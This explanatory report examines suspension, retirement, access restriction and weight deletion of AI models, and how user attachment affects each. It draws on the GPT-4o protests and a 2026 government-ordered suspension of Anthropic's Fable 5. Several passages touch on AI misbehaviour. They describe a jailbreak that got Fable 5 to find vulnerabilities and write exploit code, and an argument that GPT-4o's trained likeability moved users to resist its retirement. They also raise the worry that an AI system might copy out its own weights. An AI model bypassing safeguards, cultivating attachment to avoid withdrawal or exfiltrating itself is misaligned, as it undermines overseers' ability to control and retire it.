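# Suspension, retirement, access restriction and weight deletion: four ways of shutting down an AI model, and which of them public attachment obstructs

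## Four ways of stopping an AI model and what each leaves in place

A developer can shut down an AI model in four ways: pause it (suspension), end its regular service (retirement), keep it running for fewer people or purposes (access restriction), or destroy the trained model itself (weight deletion). Some users become attached to a particular model, out of affection or because their work depends on it, and object when a company takes it away. Whether their objections can delay a shutdown depends first on what the company is trying to stop.

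### The layers of a running model

A chatbot's operator manages four things that look like one to someone using the chatbot on a phone. The operator can often change one of them without changing the others.

A trained model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training, which the developer stores as files. These files produce no replies until someone serves the model, which means loading a copy of the weights into the memory of specialized chips in servers and running software that turns each request into an output. Users reach the servers only through a product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's claude.ai, or through an API, the interface by which other software calls a model. Each API request names a model, often by the name of a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version. The developer sets access rules for the product and the API that determine who may send requests, how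 many, and for what.

Storing a model's weights costs far less than serving the model. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes keeping the weights of old models as a "small and low-cost first step", and says the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served. A company that needs chips for a newer model therefore has good reason to stop serving the old one, but almost no financial reason to delete its weights.

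More than one company may also hold a copy of the weights. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, rents out other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. After a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies the developer's software for running and training it into accounts that the developer cannot access. A model cannot run without its weights, so those accounts presumably hold a copy of them too, which would remain if the developer deleted its own.

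### The four forms

Suspension stops a model's service while the developer states or implies that service may resume. Retirement is the planned end of a model's regular service in a product or an API. The two can look identical on the day they take effect, since requests fail and the weights remain unchanged in storage. But users of a suspended model expect it to come back, while users of a retired one usually have a recommended replacement and a date by which to switch.

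Access restriction leaves the weights and servers in place but changes who may use the model or what they may do with it. In weight deletion, the developer destroys every copy of the weights that it controls, including those on running servers, so that nobody can run the same model from them again. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, known as an open-weight release, it does not control the downloaded copies, and they still work after the deletion.

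| Form | Does the developer keep the weights? | Does the model still run anywhere? | Who loses access? | Can the developer undo it, and how fast? | Who can check that it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Yes | Perhaps inside the company, for tests | Usually all outside users | Yes, and quickly if the servers stand ready | Any user can see that service stopped; only insiders can see whether internal use did |
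| Retirement | Usually, though the word promises nothing | Often: in another product, on a partner's cloud, or inside the company | Users of the product or API in question | Yes, while the weights exist; the developer must find chips and get old software working | Any user of that product or API |
| Access restriction | Yes | Yes | People outside the permitted group, or everyone for one kind of use | Yes, almost at once, by changing the rules | People who lose access; outsiders cannot see the full list of those who keep it |
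| Weight deletion | No | Only from copies outside the developer's control | Everyone who relied on the developer's copies, and the developer too | No; a new training run gives a different model | Nobody outside without an audit, and an audit may miss a copy |

For an outsider, the four methods differ most in how easily they can be verified. Anyone can send a request and see that it fails, but that does not show whether the developer's own staff still use the model or whether its files survive. Cryptographers have worked on the related problem of how a company could prove that it has removed someone's data from a model without revealing the weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that even with such a proof, users have no way to verify that the company then serves them the corrected model. Deletion is even harder to verify, because an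 auditor who watches one file being deleted would still have to establish that no other copy exists anywhere.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) uses a different classification, sorting a developer's possible responses to a dangerous model into five groups: limits on users, on frequency of access, on capabilities and on uses, and shutdown. Under the definitions above, the first four count as access restriction, except for retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability, which produces new weights and arguably a new model. The shutdown group contains full removal from the market, cutting power to the machines, decommissioning (which covers deletion and physical destruction), and a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review approves it. This grouping suits an emergency, where the aim is to stop harm immediately. It suits the study of public pressure less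 well because it puts market withdrawal, which a company can reverse if users object, in the same group as deletion, which leaves no model to restore.

### Deprecation and retirement

Retirement usually begins with an announcement, called deprecation. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets out four statuses for its models. An Active model has full support. A Legacy model gets no more updates, and Anthropic may deprecate it later. A Deprecated model still works, but Anthropic no longer recommends it and has named a replacement and a retirement date. Once a model is Retired, the API returns a "not found" error for requests to it. None of the four statuses describes a suspension, a restriction or a deletion.

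On November 23, 2026, Anthropic notified developers that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, giving exactly the 60 days' notice that it promises as a minimum for publicly released models. Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, became Deprecated on June 9, 2026, and in early December Anthropic still listed its retirement date as "to be announced".

Companies have also changed what the words mean. In Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, as of August 2025, a deprecated model was closed to new customers but open to existing ones until retirement, so access was restricted from the announcement. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* used both "sunset" and "shut down" to mean that a model was no longer accessible. By November 2026, OpenAI had made Shutdown a formal status with a narrower meaning, that the model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. OpenAI's Shutdown is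 thus a retirement, though some developers may be able to keep using the model by buying dedicated capacity. The status does not determine what happens to the weights.

Cloud partners set their own retirement schedules, and Anthropic's dates do not apply to Bedrock or to the version of its models that Google manages. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, a model stays on Bedrock for at least 12 months after its launch there, whatever date its developer has published. Microsoft lets existing customers create new deployments of a deprecated model.

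An announcement gives people time to object only if they notice it, and many software developers seem not to notice or not to act. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, where programmers publish code and record changes to it, for changes that moved an application off a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days late. Developers given longer notice moved earlier. Anthropic's models had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89% of the moves away from them came after the end of service. OpenAI's Assistants API had a year's notice, and about one in seven moves came after the end of service.

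The Assistants API may not be typical of model retirements, because it is an interface and leaving it meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged planning. A late change also doesn't always mean that an application broke. In a hand-checked sample, coders classed 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to a live product and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault. Still, someone who first learns of a retirement from an error message has missed the period in which a protest could have delayed it.

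### One model in all four forms

Larch is an invented model that a company releases in January in a chat app, through its API and on one partner cloud. In March, engineers discover that Larch sometimes shows users fragments of other people's conversations, and the company suspends it. The app and the API return errors, and the partner switches off its service at the company's request. A few engineers keep running Larch on an isolated machine to find the fault, which turns out to be in the surrounding software. Four days later, the company restores service with the same weights.

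In June the company learns that Larch is unusually good at finding security holes in other people's programs. It restricts access so that only vetted security firms can use Larch for that work. Most users don't notice, because they never asked Larch to look for security holes.

The next January, the company announces Larch's retirement. This timing is realistic because Anthropic has historically deprecated most of its models around a year after release. Larch works as before until March, when the company removes it from the app. It stays available through the API until September, when the company limits that access to approved researchers. The partner cloud follows its own schedule and offers Larch until December.

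In October, the app no longer offers Larch, the API runs it only for approved researchers, and the weights are in storage. Users would disagree about whether the company has shut Larch down, because app subscribers lost it in March while businesses on the partner cloud still have it.

Deletion comes last. The company stops the researchers' servers and erases the stored files and the backups. It could train another model on the same data, but it would get different weights. If the contract with the cloud partner doesn't cover the partner's copy, that copy may remain after the company erases the original.

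Real models end up in similar mixtures. Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying claude.ai subscribers and, by request, on the API (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). OpenAI (2026) withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February and left the API unchanged for the time being.

### "Full shutdown" in a vetoed California bill

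Legislators have also used "shutdown" to mean stopping the servers that run a model without deleting its weights. California's SB 1047 passed the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Before training a very large model, developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown." The bill would initially have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, along with some models made by training those further.

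The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines "full shutdown" as "the cessation of operation" of the training of a covered model, a covered model under the developer's control, and all "covered model derivatives" under its control, which include unmodified copies. A developer that closed its public API but let its staff keep using the model would not have met this definition, so in that respect a full shutdown goes further than an ordinary retirement.

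The bill's definition of full shutdown would not have required the developer to delete anything. The bill defines "model weight" in the next subdivision but does not use the term there. A developer could have switched off every copy and kept the files so that it could start the model again. In the terms used above, this is a suspension that also covers internal use and training. Copies that other people had downloaded fell outside the definition because the developer did not control them. Lawyers could have disputed whether the definition covered a copy in a cloud partner's locked accounts.

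The bill also required developers to consider, when enacting a full shutdown, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This kind of dependence is much more practical than fondness for a chatbot, but in both cases people may come to rely on a model before anyone decides to stop it.

### Grades of obstruction

Obstruction means a measurable effect of public pressure on a decision to stop a model. It comes in four grades. A delay means the developer stops the model later than it had announced. A reversal means the developer withdraws an announced stop or undoes one it has already carried out. A concession means the stop goes ahead but the objectors get something, such as continued access for some of them or changes to the replacement model. A loss, the hardest grade to see from outside, means the developer stops the model as planned and on schedule but loses customers, staff time or reputation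 because of the pressure.

One case can pass through several grades. OpenAI reversed its retirement of GPT-4o in ChatGPT but retired the model half a year later, so the reversal amounted to a long delay.

A change to a shutdown plan counts as obstruction only if there is evidence that users' objections caused it, because companies change their plans for many reasons. Kim records that Google postponed the shutdown of its model Gemini 2.0 Flash by two months, from March 31 to June 1, 2026, but Kim gives no reason for the delay, so without other evidence it does not count. A company's own explanation is better evidence than a changed date, but companies have an interest in crediting their users, because doing so makes them look responsive.

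Obstruction is also easier for outsiders to see in some of the four forms than in others. Retirements have published dates, so any delay is visible. An emergency suspension may have no announced date against which to measure a delay. A company that drops a plan to delete weights may leave no public record. If the known cases include many obstructed retirements and no obstructed deletions, that could be partly because obstructed retirements are easier to see.

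Predictions and measurements have so far differed most clearly on cost. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a shutdown could break customers' applications and drive those customers to competitors. In Kim's data, only 8% of the moves that named a new model went to a different provider, though another 16% added a second provider alongside the old one. That is a modest loss for a company retiring a model from its API. But the sample leaves out programmers who abandoned their applications. It also leaves out chat app subscribers who canceled when the model they preferred was removed, and their attachment is the kind most often at issue.

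## Why attachment might obstruct one form of stopping more than another

Attachment obstructs a shutdown in two steps. First, users object to losing a model instead of accepting the loss or moving elsewhere. Then the company decides it would lose more by holding out than by giving way. Two theories, both decades older than ChatGPT, deal mainly with the first step. Psychological reactance theory describes how people respond when someone takes away a freedom, and the theory of exit and voice describes when dissatisfied customers complain instead of leaving.

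### Reactance

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who see a freedom threatened or removed feel a drive, which he called reactance, to get it back. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson, Falco and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four stages. First, a person has a freedom, meaning something they know about and feel able to do. Second, something threatens or eliminates it. Third, the person feels reactance. Fourth, they try to restore the freedom, for instance by defying the rule, or turn hostile toward whoever imposed it. The forbidden thing often becomes more attractive. In an early experiment, Brehm and his colleagues told participants that they could not choose a particular record as a gift, and the participants then rated that record more highly.

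Brehm expected reactance to be stronger when nothing else meets the same need, as it might be for a user who finds every replacement model cold. Rosenberg and colleagues note that few studies have tested this part of the theory. They also say that people may stop feeling reactance and give up when their efforts to restore a freedom fail.

Other research found almost the opposite, that people talk themselves into liking restrictions. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people's response depends on how absolute a restriction is. They predicted that people would rationalize absolute restrictions, meaning those that are complete, certain and permanent, but fight those that are partial, uncertain or temporary.

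In an experiment by Laurin and colleagues, 76 students read that lower city speed limits would improve safety. Some then read that the limits would definitely take effect, and others that they would take effect if a majority of officials voted for them, which was likely. Compared with students who read nothing about a decision, those told the limits were definite viewed them more favorably, and those told they were likely viewed them less favorably, though the second difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). Frequent drivers accounted for both effects. A second experiment, with 258 US residents, found the same pattern for a ban on using phones while driving, but only when the ban applied to the United States and not to India. Participants resisted a ban that officials would almost certainly pass about as much as a more doubtful one, so even a slim chance of avoiding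 the ban was enough to provoke resistance. Laurin's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, is that wanting a forbidden thing more is useful only to someone who still has a chance of getting it back.

By this reasoning, deletion should provoke the least resistance once it has happened, because it is permanent and users cannot get the model back. Suspension is temporary and access restriction is partial, so both should provoke more. These predictions go beyond the evidence, since both experiments varied only how certain the restriction was, not how long it would last or how many people it covered. The frequent-driver result does suggest that restricting something few users do will anger few users.

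Retirement is harder to classify because the company means it to be permanent, but users may know that the company can undo it. Laurin and colleagues suspect that whether people see a restriction as absolute matters more than whether it is. They suggest that citizens who watch a similar regime fall elsewhere stop seeing their own as permanent. Similarly, users who have seen a company reverse one retirement will likely fight the next one harder.

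People resisted measures such as smoking bans, seatbelt laws and speed limits much more before they took effect than afterwards, according to seven studies by Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Robert Böhm that Becker (2025) summarizes for the Technical University of Munich. In the experiments, half the participants judged a measure that was about to start and the other half judged one that had supposedly been in force for a year. The researchers found that people think mostly about their own losses beforehand and give more weight to the benefits for society later. A long notice period would therefore prolong the strongest resistance. But a person who has lost a favorite chatbot may never see any benefit to society in its absence, so resistance to a retirement might not fade as it does after a smoking ban.

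### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that customers of a declining business can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of improvement (voice). They tend to complain less when leaving is easier. He later explained that he had treated exit as generally free of burden except for loyal customers, while voice takes time, effort and sometimes money.

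A programmer who uses a model to sort invoices can usually switch to another after some testing, but someone who regards a model as a companion may have no equivalent to switch to. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, a study of posts protesting the removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, Lai (2026) argues that these users saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model. Moving to a rival would have meant starting over with a different companion, so protest was the only response left. Lai found few posts about switching, which fits this explanation. However, people who had already switched would have had less reason to post under a hashtag demanding the model's return.

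For retirement, the theory predicts the loudest protest when the company is the model's only supplier. If the same model remains on a partner's cloud, or users can download its weights, they can leave the company without losing the model, so protest should shrink. A short suspension gives users a third option, waiting, which is easier for most of them than leaving or organizing. People excluded by an access restriction can switch to another model or apply to join the permitted group. Deletion removes the last way to get the model back, but this matters only to people who still hope for its return.

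The predictions of reactance theory and of exit and voice theory therefore differ most for suspension. Hope that the model will return should make people resist more according to reactance theory, but make them more patient according to exit and voice theory.

Loud protest does not always change a company's decision, because customers with nowhere else to go seem to pose little threat to its income. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa discusses scholars who conclude that people have power only if they can leave easily. He objects that these scholars ignore how limited options for leaving push people into collective action. Chatbot subscribers have some of both kinds of power, because they can't take the model with them but can cancel their subscriptions, and a company can count the cancellations.

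### Three rival hypotheses

Retirement might meet the most obstruction because users feel the loss every day and often know the date in advance. An announced date gives a campaign a specific demand and time to gather support. The company can also meet that demand, since it normally keeps the weights and already knows how to run the model.

But notice also helps the company. Users can save their conversations, try the replacement and finish work in progress, and some will have lost interest by the final day. The most famous protest followed OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, a retirement that came without warning. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, describes his surprise that the company withdrew its older models on the day it launched GPT-5. Users may have been reacting to the loss, the suddenness or both, so the protest doesn't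 settle whether notice helps or hurts.

Attachment might obstruct deletion more than retirement because deletion is final. A user can put up with a retirement in the hope that the company will change its mind, but deletion ends that hope, and someone who thinks of the model as a person may regard it as killing. Brehm's definition of a freedom includes things people could do in the future, so even a user who lost access long ago could feel that deletion takes something away. Storing a model also costs little, so companies could easily afford to grant a demand not to delete it.

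When a company deletes a retired model without announcing it, users see no change, and many former users have moved on by then. Users also seem to speak of killing a model when they only lose access to it. The plea in the title of Lai's study came from a user protesting the removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and OpenAI brought that model back within days, so its weights had not been deleted. If losing access already feels like a death, deletion may cause most users little further distress, and any protest against it would come mainly from the few who follow what companies do with old models.

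Sudden suspension gives users no time to prepare. A writer may lose a collaborator in the middle of a chapter, and a business may have no substitute ready. Laurin and colleagues concede that some restrictions, even absolute ones, may be too sudden for people to rationalize. That would make a sudden suspension harder to accept than the simple version of their theory implies.

But users are more likely to be patient with a pause. The company usually gives an urgent reason, such as a fault that exposes private data, and users who expect the model back next week have little reason to organize. Many suspensions would end before a petition gathered signatures. When service resumes, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the company fixed the fault or gave in to pressure. If the company keeps extending the pause without explanation, users will presumably lose patience and may treat the suspension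 as a retirement.

Attachment is less likely to obstruct access restriction because restriction divides users. Those who keep the model have little reason to join the protests of those who lose it, and if the restriction covers only dangerous uses, the people affected may not want to complain in public. Attachment might be a greater obstacle to restricting companionship, because attached users would lose exactly what they value while the model kept running for everyone else.

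### The bargain over preserved weights

If users resist a retirement because it is final, a company might reduce that resistance by promising to keep the weights. Users would lose the model, but not permanently, and the company could bring it back if the retirement proved to be a mistake. Lai similarly suggests that archives or optional access to old models could reopen a form of exit and make confrontation less likely.

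In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models and those in significant internal use, partly for the sake of users who value particular models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomes the promise but also wants some form of continued access. Among the reactions he collects, some people told Anthropic to publish the weights, and one wanted the company to keep running old models or, if it would not pay for that, to let a trusted third party run them. These people treated storage as a starting point for further demands. The experiments on absoluteness suggest that this may be because people fight restrictions they think they can reverse, and users can infer from the promise that retirement is reversible. The promise could therefore reduce users' grief and still encourage them to campaign.

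The mathematician Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, objects on safety grounds to Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights. He imagines Anthropic discovering that a model it has already released is extremely good at designing biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. The company would need to stop the model quickly, and keeping the weights afterwards could be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. He thinks this is plausible enough that Anthropic should not have made the promise. The announcement contains no exception for a dangerous model.

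Deciding whether to keep the weights means comparing two risks. The first is the chance that the retirement was a mistake, multiplied by the value of having the model back. The second is the chance that the model is dangerous, multiplied by the chance that a copy escapes and by the harm it would do. For an ordinary model that newer models have surpassed, the second risk is probably small, and keeping the weights is a sensible precaution. For a model withdrawn because of a dangerous ability, the second risk could be enormous. More secure storage lowers the chance of escape. A commenter on Haggstrom's post suggested an offline, high-security facility where researchers could study the model for a limited time before permanent deletion.

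If the bargain works, users object less, so a company can withdraw a harmful model from the public sooner. But deletion becomes harder, because the company has to break a public promise if it later decides that the weights themselves are too dangerous to keep.

### Whether a model's appeal protects it

Some people at AI companies see attachment as a safety problem in itself. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* attributes the strongest version of this view to an OpenAI researcher who posts on X as "Roon". Developers had trained GPT-4o partly on people's ratings of its replies, which rewarded pleasing replies. Users grew fond of the model, used it more and then campaigned to keep it. Roon takes this campaign as evidence that the model had influenced its users to act in ways that hindered its retirement. In November 2025 he called GPT-4o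 "insufficiently aligned" and said he hoped it would die soon. He later apologized for the wording but not for the argument.

If training rewards likeable behavior and companies hesitate to withdraw models that people like, likeable models will last longer, including those with faults that their users don't notice. This could happen even if the models don't want anything. The public evidence for the claim is thin. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) repeats it but cites the VentureBeat article, so the paper is not independent confirmation.

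People who objected to losing GPT-4o may simply have been defending a useful service. OpenAI said it restored the model after some paying subscribers asked for more time to move important work, such as generating creative ideas. ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users* quotes the company as adding that these subscribers preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI said their feedback had improved the personality of later models. Usefulness and warmth are difficult to separate here, since warmth may help make a model useful for talking through a bad day.

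Keeman and Keeman's measurements help show whether users were defending a model with hidden faults. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each on GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models. Average empathy scores were nearly identical, at 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for the newer GPT-5-mini. GPT-4o did worse at recognizing a crisis (8.41 against 9.20), and its score fell to 3.6 early in a conversation in which a minor disclosed self-harm. But it did better at avoiding unsafe advice (9.70 against 9.28). An AI system scored the conversations on a platform that the first author's company sells, and the tests used an August 2024 snapshot that may have differed from the GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew a year later. If the scores are accurate, they give some support to Roon's worry, because users were defending a model that could miss a crisis. They don't show that its replacement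 was safer in every respect, or that users would have kept defending GPT-4o if they had known about the fault.

### Predictions

A fair test of which form of stopping attachment obstructs most compares the shares of suspensions, retirements, access restrictions and weight deletions that companies delay or reverse under pressure, among models of similar popularity. Counting protests would not settle the question, because companies retire models often and seldom announce a deletion.

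| Prediction | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment obstructs retirement most | Companies delay or reverse a larger share of retirements than of other stops, even when they give long notice | Popular models retire on schedule with little protest when users get enough warning |
| Attachment obstructs deletion most | People who lost access long ago object to an announced deletion, and the company keeps the weights | Former users ignore announced deletions |
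| Attachment obstructs sudden suspension most | Protest makes a company resume service before it has fixed the problem | Users wait, and service resumes only after the repair |
| Hope of reversal feeds resistance | Protest grows after a company has reversed an earlier retirement | Users fight stops that look final just as hard |
| Lack of an exit feeds protest | Protest is weaker where users can still get the same model elsewhere | Protest is equally strong where another supplier still offers the model |
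| A promise to keep the weights lowers resistance | Retirements with such a promise meet less protest than similar ones without it | Campaigners use the stored weights as an argument for restoring the model |
| A model's appeal shields it from withdrawal | Users keep defending a likeable model after learning of a serious fault, and the company keeps it longer than an equally useful but less likeable one | Protest fades once a replacement does the same work equally well |

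## Suspending a model for days or weeks

Reactance theory implies that users who expect a model to return will fight its suspension, while the theory of exit and voice implies that most will wait. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer, and began restoring them two weeks later. The case is publicly documented in detail, but it is an imperfect test of either theory because the US government ordered the suspension and Anthropic opposed it.

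### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, and some users resented the model's limits from the start. The day after launch, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, complained that he had lost access to cutting-edge models for his work in an "under the table fashion" (Fortune, 2026).

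At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Its main demand, reproduced in News Times (2026), was that Anthropic obtain an individual license, until further notice, before exporting or transferring either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The order therefore covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane.

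On paper this was an access restriction, since US citizens could have kept using Fable 5. But Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, since an internet address shows only their approximate location. That night the company disabled both models for everyone, which turned the restriction into a suspension. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

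### The dispute over the safeguard bypass

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. Prompted this way, the model identified some software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. That evening, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

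Lutnick's stated fear was broader than one jailbreak. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

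Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws it exposed were minor. It later found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company argued that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling models on this standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

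Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that the company had likened its product to a weapon so often that officials came to believe it. Others suspected retaliation, because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist.

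The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law, and an expert told Reuters that the department had never used this particular power. Customers use Fable 5 remotely, without receiving a copy of the weights, and export rules had not generally treated remote access as an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department often sends such private letters about semiconductor sales to particular customers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

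Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. When asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

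Anthropic's tests are the most detailed public evidence about the jailbreak, but the company was testing its own product while trying to get it back on sale. Even if Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things, that would not resolve the separate concern about who was using Mythos 5.

### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. In a letter on June 26, Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, and to let its own foreign employees use it again. The letter did not mention Fable 5. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organizations, as it had been before the order.

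In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which made the restored Fable 5 slightly worse for some of the people who had wanted it back. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and users see a notice.

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's final letter contains three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for releasing present and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised officials earlier access to its most capable models for testing before release. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but did not define a breach.

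### Who objected, and to what

The most organized protest came from security professionals. On June 14, two days after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. SC Media reports that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, led the effort. In the letter, posted at freefable.org, the signatories made a technical case rather than appealing to affection for the model. They argued that models of this class are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding security flaws, and that the jailbreak only allowed a kind of code review that defenders do routinely.

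Four members of Congress, two Democrats and two Republicans, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked twelve questions, including what evidence supported the order, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who would decide when the public got access back. They also mentioned that businesses, public agencies and researchers had come to rely on such systems.

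Companies outside the United States worried about reliability. Fortune (2026) described European businesses as unsettled to discover that a foreign government could cut off software they used every day, "with no warning and no appeal". According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the directive established that officials can withdraw a commercially served model at any time, usually leaving the customer without a contractual remedy. Spencer Fane explains that contracts commonly provide credits for short outages and may allow termination after a long absence, but a suspension of two or three weeks falls between the two.

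The political debate in Europe was about sovereignty. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, records calls for more independent European AI from politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a centrist French presidential candidate, and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right. According to The Decoder, a European Commission spokesman told reporters that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) treated the order as another step toward normalizing such cut-offs. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, disagreed. He thought the order might be misguided or disproportionate, but saw no deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

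The protesters expressed little affection for Fable 5 in these objections. They wanted a capable tool back, or assurance that no government could take the next one away. Their complaints had little in common with those made after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when some users mourned it as a companion.

Not everyone wanted the suspension to end quickly, either. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who called the order "cartoonish", speculated that people worried that AI threatens humanity, perhaps including some Anthropic employees, might welcome anything that slowed development.

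### Whether protest shortened the suspension

There is little sign that it did. When Lutnick partly lifted the controls, he cited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic and said appropriate safeguards were in place. His final letter tied lifting the controls to the company's commitments. Customers had no formal part in the negotiations.

The order in which access returned also fits a security bargain better than a response to public anger. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, for organizations the government had approved. The general public waited longer for Fable 5, and foreign governments and companies did not know when they would get either model. A government trying to quiet the protests would more likely have restored access first to the users who were complaining.

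Protest may still have had some influence privately. The security experts backed Anthropic's technical case just as its staff began negotiating in Washington. The members of Congress asked for answers by June 26, the day of the partial return. A Commerce Department spokesman stressed the government's speed, "in just two weeks", which suggests that officials knew the delay looked bad. But none of this shows that Lutnick would have kept the controls longer without the protests.

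The government also had less to lose from angry users than a company does, because cancelled subscriptions reduce Anthropic's revenue but not the Commerce Department's. Anthropic said on the first night that it was working to restore access, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Users could therefore threaten only the party that already agreed with them. Their pressure also did not delay the suspension, since Anthropic carried it out within hours.

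Service resumed only after Anthropic had added a new safeguard. This is evidence against the prediction that protest over a sudden suspension would get a model restored before its fault was fixed. The evidence is weak because Anthropic never agreed that the original fault justified a suspension.

### What Fable 5's users did without it

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) shows more exactly how much some programmers missed the model. Hua used the suspension as a natural experiment, since the government had taken Fable 5 away for reasons unrelated to how anyone was using it. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a line to a programmer's work naming the model that helped. Hua searched public GitHub projects for these lines and found 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days.

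In those three days, Fable 5 was named in 82% of their pull requests (proposals to change a project's code). During the suspension, its share fell to 0.9%, and Opus 4.8 was named in about three-quarters. In the two weeks after Fable 5 came back, it was named in only 27%.

Hua then asked whether the developers had got less done without Fable 5. The measure was the share of pull requests that someone merged, or accepted into the project, within seven days. For each developer, Hua compared the share during the suspension with the shares before and after it, when Fable 5 was available. To remove changes that affected everyone, Hua used 8,908 developers who worked with Opus 4.8 and never with Fable 5 as a comparison group. If $\beta_1$ is the adjusted difference between the three days before the suspension and the suspension itself, and $\beta_3$ the same difference for the two weeks afterwards,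 the estimated effect of having Fable 5 is their average:

$$\frac{\beta_1 + \beta_3}{2}$$

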